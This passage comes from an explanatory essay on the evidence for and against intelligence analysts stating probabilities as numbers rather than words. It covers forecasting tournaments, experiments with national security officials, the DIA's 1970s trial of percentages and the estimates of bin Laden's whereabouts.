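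Accuracy and the number of questions a person answered both strongly predicted a high threshold. Training raised the threshold by about two-thirds of a bin and teamwork by about half a bin. The project assigned both at random, so the gains probably aren't explained by differences between the people who received them and those who didn't.

Numeracy, education and several measures of reasoning style predicted almost nothing about how much accuracy the volunteers lost to rounding, once the researchers had controlled for how accurate they were. The simple correlations in the 2015 draft were also weak, at 0.08 for numeracy and 0.02 for education. This is evidence against the idea that only Kent's "mathematicians" can use fine probabilities. But the volunteers were unusually well educated, so the results are weak evidence about people who find numbers difficult. In the sample Moore and colleagues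 studied, 63% had a master's degree or a doctorate and fewer than 1% had not finished university.

### Do people who use finer numbers forecast better?

Forecasters who could choose any percentage usually chose round ones. In the 2018 data, 49% of forecasts were multiples of ten and 25% were other multiples of five. Mellers and colleagues found that each person used an average of 22 different probabilities in the second year of the tournament and 30 in each of the third and fourth. Even someone who used only multiples of ten would have 11 values to choose from, more than the official scale offers.

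Tetlock and Dan Gardner make a stronger claim in a passage of *Superforecasting* quoted by Econlib (2015). They report that Mellers found that forecasters who gave estimates in multiples of 10 percentage points were less accurate than those who used multiples of 5, who were less accurate than those who used single points. She also found that superforecasters lost accuracy even when she rounded their forecasts to the nearest 5 points, while ordinary forecasters lost little when she rounded theirs to the nearest 20.

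The 2019 chapter by Mellers and colleagues supports part of this account. It reports that rounding superforecasters' estimates to the nearest 10 or 33 percentage points significantly reduced accuracy, but it does not mention a test at 5 points.

The link between precise numbers and accuracy is also weaker evidence than the rounding test. Careful people may both research a question thoroughly and choose 63% over 60%, in which case making a careless forecaster estimate to the nearest percentage point would not improve accuracy. In the 2018 study, people who used fewer multiples of ten did not have higher thresholds after the researchers accounted for skill and effort. Econlib's reviewer adds that the pattern could easily reverse if it became widely known, presumably because poor forecasters could imitate the precision of good ones.

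### Would intelligence analysts lose as much?

Unlike most analysts, the volunteers worked on questions with clear answers, learned the outcomes within months, and saw their scores. Friedman and colleagues expect professional analysts to make even finer distinctions, because they receive more training and work more closely with colleagues. They may be right, but the officials in Friedman's later survey were overconfident, which suggests that professional experience alone is not enough.

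The forecasts were also short-range, made on average 76 days before a question closed. Friedman and colleagues conclude that their findings do not depend on short horizons. Rounding did still reduce accuracy on longer-range forecasts, but the size of the loss changed. In the 2015 draft, superforecasters' average loss from rounding to the official scale was 6.0% across all their forecasts, but only 1.3% on those made at least 83 days ahead. Rounding these longer-range forecasts into two bins still produced a loss of 161.5%. The official scale might therefore lose very little accuracy in strategic assessments that look a year ahead, but the project has no data on forecasts that look several years ahead.

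The project's questions also did not cover present facts, such as whether a terrorist is hiding in a particular house. Friedman and colleagues expect people to make finer distinctions in probability about such facts than about future events, but they had no data to test this.

The most important limitation is that all the forecasters in the study gave percentages, and the researchers simulated the verbal scales afterwards. They defend this by arguing that an analyst who chooses a term from an official scale must already have a rough number in mind, and that nobody can score a phrase such as "high confidence" without guessing what number it stands for. The first argument is reasonable for the official scale, whose terms have defined ranges.

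The simulation assumes that analysts always choose the correct term and that readers always take it to mean the middle of its range. The Canadian research that Mandel and Irwin reviewed suggests that readers do not, so using words probably loses more accuracy than the simulation estimates. The simulation also cannot show whether asking for a number changes the analyst's judgment. Testing that would require randomly assigning people to use words or numbers.

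Words can also hide changes in an estimate. An analyst whose estimate rises from 21% to 44% as evidence accumulates would call the event "unlikely" throughout. Friedman and colleagues argue in the 2015 draft that numbers make small revisions easier, and that agencies would benefit from using them internally even if they published only words. The Canadian division that Mandel and Barnes studied worked this way.

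## Do numbers mislead the people who write and read them?

Many intelligence officers oppose percentages because they think numbers make people reason worse. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, warns that a numerical probability conveys "a degree of precision that does not exist". In a 2007 estimate, the National Intelligence Council said that precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, call this concern the fear of "illusions of rigor". A leader who reads "70%" may think analysts measured something, and take a risk the evidence does not justify.

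Another complaint is that analysts do not think in numbers and will make avoidable mistakes if they have to give percentages. People do generally prefer to express uncertainty in words, according to Dhami (2018), in *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis*. She also cites Barnes's account of Canadian analysts, who resisted numbers because they found them hard to calculate, feared giving a false sense of precision, and worried that managers would use the numbers to grade analysts. Some critics go further and deny that a unique event, such as one leader's next decision, has a probability at all.

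### The Defense Intelligence Agency's percentages

In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) began putting percentages into selected reports, and letters from A to C to show the analyst's confidence in the sources. Marchio recounts that the agency then surveyed 750 readers of its short intelligence notices. Only 128 replied, but most of them favoured the percentages and thought the numbers increased their confidence in the agency's judgments. They had little enthusiasm for the letters. In July the agency dropped the letters and began giving a percentage for every major judgment in the notices. The agency continued this practice until at least August 1977, and probably for about two years after that.

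Readers in the survey liked numbers, but the survey does not show that numbers helped them. Lowenthal would fear greater confidence in the agency's judgments, and several analysts in the trial warned that percentages could suggest unjustified precision.

Marchio found no document explaining why the practice ended. He gives most weight to the departure of the officials who had pushed for it. Don Mathis, an analyst who wrote the notices, blamed poor training and the agency's failure to track the accuracy of its judgments. Demand for numbers was also weak elsewhere. A 1977 study based on interviews with 97 producers and users of intelligence found little concern about the usual words for probability.

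Numbers remained rare. Dhami cites a count in which only 4% of 379 National Intelligence Estimates from 1964 to 1994 contained a numerical probability. In 2011 the National Research Council urged US agencies to use numbers whenever possible, and by late 2014 ODNI was proposing to give analysts the option. But on 5 January 2015, three days after the date of the current American directive, the DIA told analysts that it "does not condone" using percentages to state likelihood. Its guidelines contained 34 verbal terms.

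It is unclear whether the DIA's rule is still in force. In *Re-envisioning and Calibrating Certainty, Probability, and Confidence in Qualitative Analytic Judgments*, Levin (December 2025) described verbal scales as still in general use in American and British services.

### Do numbers make readers take more risks?

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested these fears in two experiments and registered their hypotheses in advance. The participants were 407 national security professionals, most of them US military officers at or just below the rank of colonel, and 3,017 people recruited online.

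In the first experiment, participants read proposals for a raid to rescue hostages in Syria, a drone strike, and aid to local forces fighting insurgents. The researchers randomly chose whether each person saw probabilities as words or as percentages, and whether the odds were favourable, neutral or unfavourable. In the neutral hostage scenario, for example, some people read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the compound and others read that the chance was 65%. Participants then used seven-point scales to rate their support for the operation and their support for waiting for more information.

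The table shows how average support for the operation changed when people read numbers instead of words.

| Participants | Neutral hostage scenario | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials at the National War College | −0.92 | −0.10 (not significant) |
| 199 officials at Air University | −0.81 | saw only the hostage scenario |
| Online participants | −0.98 | −0.45 |

These results are strong evidence that numbers do not embolden decision-makers. At Air University, numbers also raised support for waiting from 3.14 to 4.11, and both changes there were about half a standard deviation. Numbers did not significantly increase support for action even when the odds were favourable, so they did not simply amplify the analysts' message.

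The evidence that numbers make officials more cautious is weaker. Across all the scenarios, the War College officials' support barely changed, and it dropped significantly only in the neutral hostage scenario.

That drop may have come from a difference in the odds people imagined rather than from the numerical format. The researchers replaced each word with roughly the middle of its range on an older official scale, which made "unlikely" about 35%. But in earlier research that Friedman and colleagues cite, people usually took "unlikely" to mean about 16%. So when analysts in the hostage scenario called it "unlikely" that the raid would harm civilians, people who read the word may have imagined about half the risk that others saw as a number. If so, the experiment is weaker evidence that numbers encourage caution, but good evidence that words can make an operation seem safer than analysts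 mean.

### Do numbers make analysts overconfident?

Unlike the rounding study, the second experiment randomly assigned participants to answer either in percentages or with seven verbal terms. The War College officials and 1,561 online participants answered 35 questions, such as how likely it was that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. To score both groups in the same way, the researchers converted the words and the percentages to the same set of average values.

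Officials who used numbers had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used words, and the gap among online participants was 11%. The gaps shrank to 6% and 4% when the researchers interpreted each term the way people usually do, but they remained statistically significant.

Officials who used numbers did worse because their answers were more extreme, averaging 26 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 19 for those who used words. Friedman and colleagues suggest this could be because someone who is nearly sure may start at 100% and come down only to 95%, whereas someone choosing a phrase may settle on "very likely", which covers much lower probabilities. Skill with numbers did not explain the gap, which counts against the idea that less numerate analysts have trouble expressing their judgments as percentages.

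Most of the harm seemed to fall on the least accurate people. Without the worst-scoring quarter of each sample, the gap was 5% among officials and 3% online. Among people who scored better than the median, the gap was not significant. These comparisons probably understate the harm, because if using numbers pushed some people into the bottom quarter, leaving out that quarter removes part of the effect. Ranking people by accuracy on a separate set of questions would have avoided this problem.

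Friedman's 2025 survey found that using words instead of numbers does not eliminate overconfidence, and the Canadian analysts were underconfident even though they used numbers. Friedman and colleagues expect training to reduce the problem.

### Do readers understand words, numbers or both?

Dhami describes a study in which Wallsten and colleagues asked 119 CIA analysts to list the phrases they used for probability and match them to wheels with known odds. The analysts listed 170 different phrases. Each analyst was fairly consistent, but they did not share a vocabulary. This suggests that analysts have degrees of belief they could turn into numbers, and that much of the confusion arises when other people interpret their words. A 1975 CIA handbook, quoted by Marchio, had already reported that analysts switched to numbers fairly easily.

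Official scales are supposed to get writers and readers to agree on what probability terms mean. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested four ways of showing 924 people the numerical ranges behind the American terms. Mandel and Irwin thought that the study had measured agreement too harshly, and they reanalysed its data in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* (2021). They still concluded that agencies' current methods do not produce this agreement.

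In an experiment with 1,202 people, Mandel and Irwin (2023) compared probabilities expressed in words, in numbers, and in words followed by numbers. Both formats with numbers produced closer agreement with the official meanings than words alone. They also helped people distinguish low probabilities from high ones and made answers less likely to cluster at 50%.

An agency that insists on words could choose ones that readers understand better. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) tested scales based on evidence about how people use probability terms. They found that people understood these scales better than the American and British scales of the time.

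Probability words can also imply a recommendation. In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) found that words conveyed the implied recommendation more clearly than the probability, while numbers conveyed the probability more clearly than the recommendation. Intelligence analysts are supposed to inform decisions rather than make them, so this is an argument for numbers.

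### Can a one-off event have a probability?

Levin, who has worked in intelligence for 30 years, argues that analysts often cannot calculate a probability for one person's behaviour. His example is a man called Jeremy, who went to four of the last 17 parties he was invited to. That is about 24%, but the figure changes if the analyst takes account of the host, the weather or other factors. If a colleague invites Jeremy on a road trip for the first time, the analyst has no past cases to count. Levin says that Jeremy will either go or not go, and that "he will probably go" describes how certain the analyst is.

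Levin therefore wants analysts to rate their certainty on a scale from 50% to 99%. An analyst who thinks an attack has a 10% chance would report 90% certainty that it will not happen. But these are two ways of stating the same belief, and they receive the same Brier score. If no attack comes, (0.1 − 0)² and (0.9 − 1)² both equal 0.01. Levin's argument is about what the number refers to, so it isn't a reason to leave the number out. He would keep the verbal scale for readers because they already know it.

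In *War and Chance*, Friedman (2019) agrees that the most important probabilities in foreign policy are subjective. He replies to sceptics that if such judgments meant nothing, nobody could say that one policy was more likely to succeed than another, and most policy debates would be pointless. In the chapter *Subjective Probability and International Politics*, he argues that anyone who thinks these judgments contain any insight can always express that insight clearly, including as a percentage.

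Decision theorists have a standard way to turn a judgment into a number. Suppose an analyst can win a prize by betting either that a government will fall this year or that she will draw a black ball from an urn of 100 balls. If she prefers to bet on the government falling when 30 of the balls are black, but on the urn when 50 are, her probability that the government will fall lies between 30% and 50%. Varying the number of black balls narrows the range. The resulting number is coherent but not necessarily accurate.

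### When the exact number changes the decision

Consider an operation that gains 100 if it succeeds and loses 50 if it fails. If the probability of success is p, the expected gain is:

100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50

The operation breaks even when p is one-third. At 30% it loses 5 on average, and at 40% it gains 10. Both chances are "unlikely" on the American scale, so a leader who has only the word cannot tell whether to go ahead. If the break-even point were 60%, the word would be enough. But analysts often do not know how leaders value success and failure, so they cannot know when the word is enough.

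Friedman's main complaint in *War and Chance* is that foreign policy debates often leave out the chance of success. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal recommended sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan because this offered "the best prospect for success". An option can be the best available and still not be worth taking. In the example above, raising the chance of success from 10% to 25% would leave an expected loss of 12.5.

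### The search for Osama bin Laden

In spring 2011 President Barack Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden unit said 95%. The agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, said about 60%, and teams assigned to argue the sceptical case gave estimates as low as 30% or 40%. Other estimates were reportedly around 70% or 80%. Obama later complained that the numbers had "disguised uncertainty".

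The case shows that numbers do not guarantee clarity, but part of the trouble was that people confused probability with analytic confidence. The figures were estimates of the chance that bin Laden was there, not of how good the evidence was. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, later described them as "percentages of confidence" and said he did not find them particularly meaningful.

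In *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2015) argue that a range of estimates can always be reduced to a single figure. For example, giving equal weight to estimates of 95%, 75%, 60% and 35% produces about 66%, so the disagreement does not make the odds 50-50. When the gain from success and the loss from failure are fixed, a leader who averages the probabilities first gets the same expected gain as one who calculates the expected gain for each estimate and then averages the results.

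Obama reportedly called the decision a coin flip. In an interview carried by WUSF (2014), a Florida radio station, Friedman said this gave the most weight to the lowest and least credible estimates. The economist John Kay rejects this reading in *The Point Of Probabilities*, because he thinks Obama's later complaint shows that Obama was not putting the odds at 50%. Whatever Obama meant, he could not have learned from an average of the estimates whether to wait. If another month of surveillance might have moved the 66% to 95% or 20%, waiting could have been worthwhile. If nothing was likely to change it, delay would only have given bin Laden time to leave. Friedman and Zeckhauser think statements of confidence are most useful when leaders can learn from them how far new evidence might shift an estimate.

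An estimate can also combine a high probability with low confidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, describe how CIA director Michael Hayden briefed President George W. Bush in 2007 about a suspected Syrian nuclear reactor. Hayden was virtually certain that it was part of a weapons programme, but he gave the judgment low confidence because he could not find the other parts of such a programme. Bush decided not to strike, because his policy of pre-emption required reliable evidence of an imminent threat. A percentage alone would have omitted the low confidence, which mattered most to his decision.

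### Blame and the book's critics

Analysts may also avoid numbers because a precise forecast is easier to hold against them. Friedman argues in *War and Chance* that being vague can expose them to more blame, because critics can interpret a vague estimate in whatever way makes it look most mistaken. His evidence includes experiments and a review of past intelligence failures.

Collins and Mandel's experiments partly support this argument. When an event happened that a forecaster had called improbable, people found the forecaster more credible if the forecast had used a number. Forecasters were more credible with words when the event did not happen, and the format made no difference for high-probability forecasts. Numbers therefore gave some protection in the case that analysts probably fear most, when something they called unlikely happens.

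A CIA officer writing under the pen name Charles Heard (2019) reviewed Friedman's book for the agency's journal and found it rigorous but close to naive about how governments make decisions. He argued that policymaking is competitive and political, and that officials choosing between options can rarely reopen the whole policy, so they may have good reason to discuss only which option is best. He also warned that leaders remember their own history in ways that flatter them. This weakens Friedman's use of presidents' complaints as evidence, including Kennedy's complaint after the Bay of Pigs that nobody had warned him. Even so, Heard wanted analysts to stop instinctively recoiling from numbers.

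Purdue (2019), reviewing the book for *Times Higher Education*, was unconvinced by Friedman's attempt to make military planning more scientific. He agreed that chance has decided many campaigns, through storms that destroyed fleets or the unexpected death of a monarch. But such surprises are a reason to make estimates less extreme, and they do not make vague estimates more useful.

Major Spencer Reed, a US Air Force officer who reviewed the book for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, objected that Friedman used tactical scenarios such as hostage rescues to support claims about national policy. This is a real limit of the experiments. A raid has a clear outcome and a few risks that analysts can list, whereas a decision to go to war has many possible outcomes, and leaders may disagree about what counts as success. Reed also complained that Friedman says little about who should put his standards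 into practice, or how. The DIA's trial suggests that this matters, since the agency stopped using percentages soon after the officials who had asked for them left.
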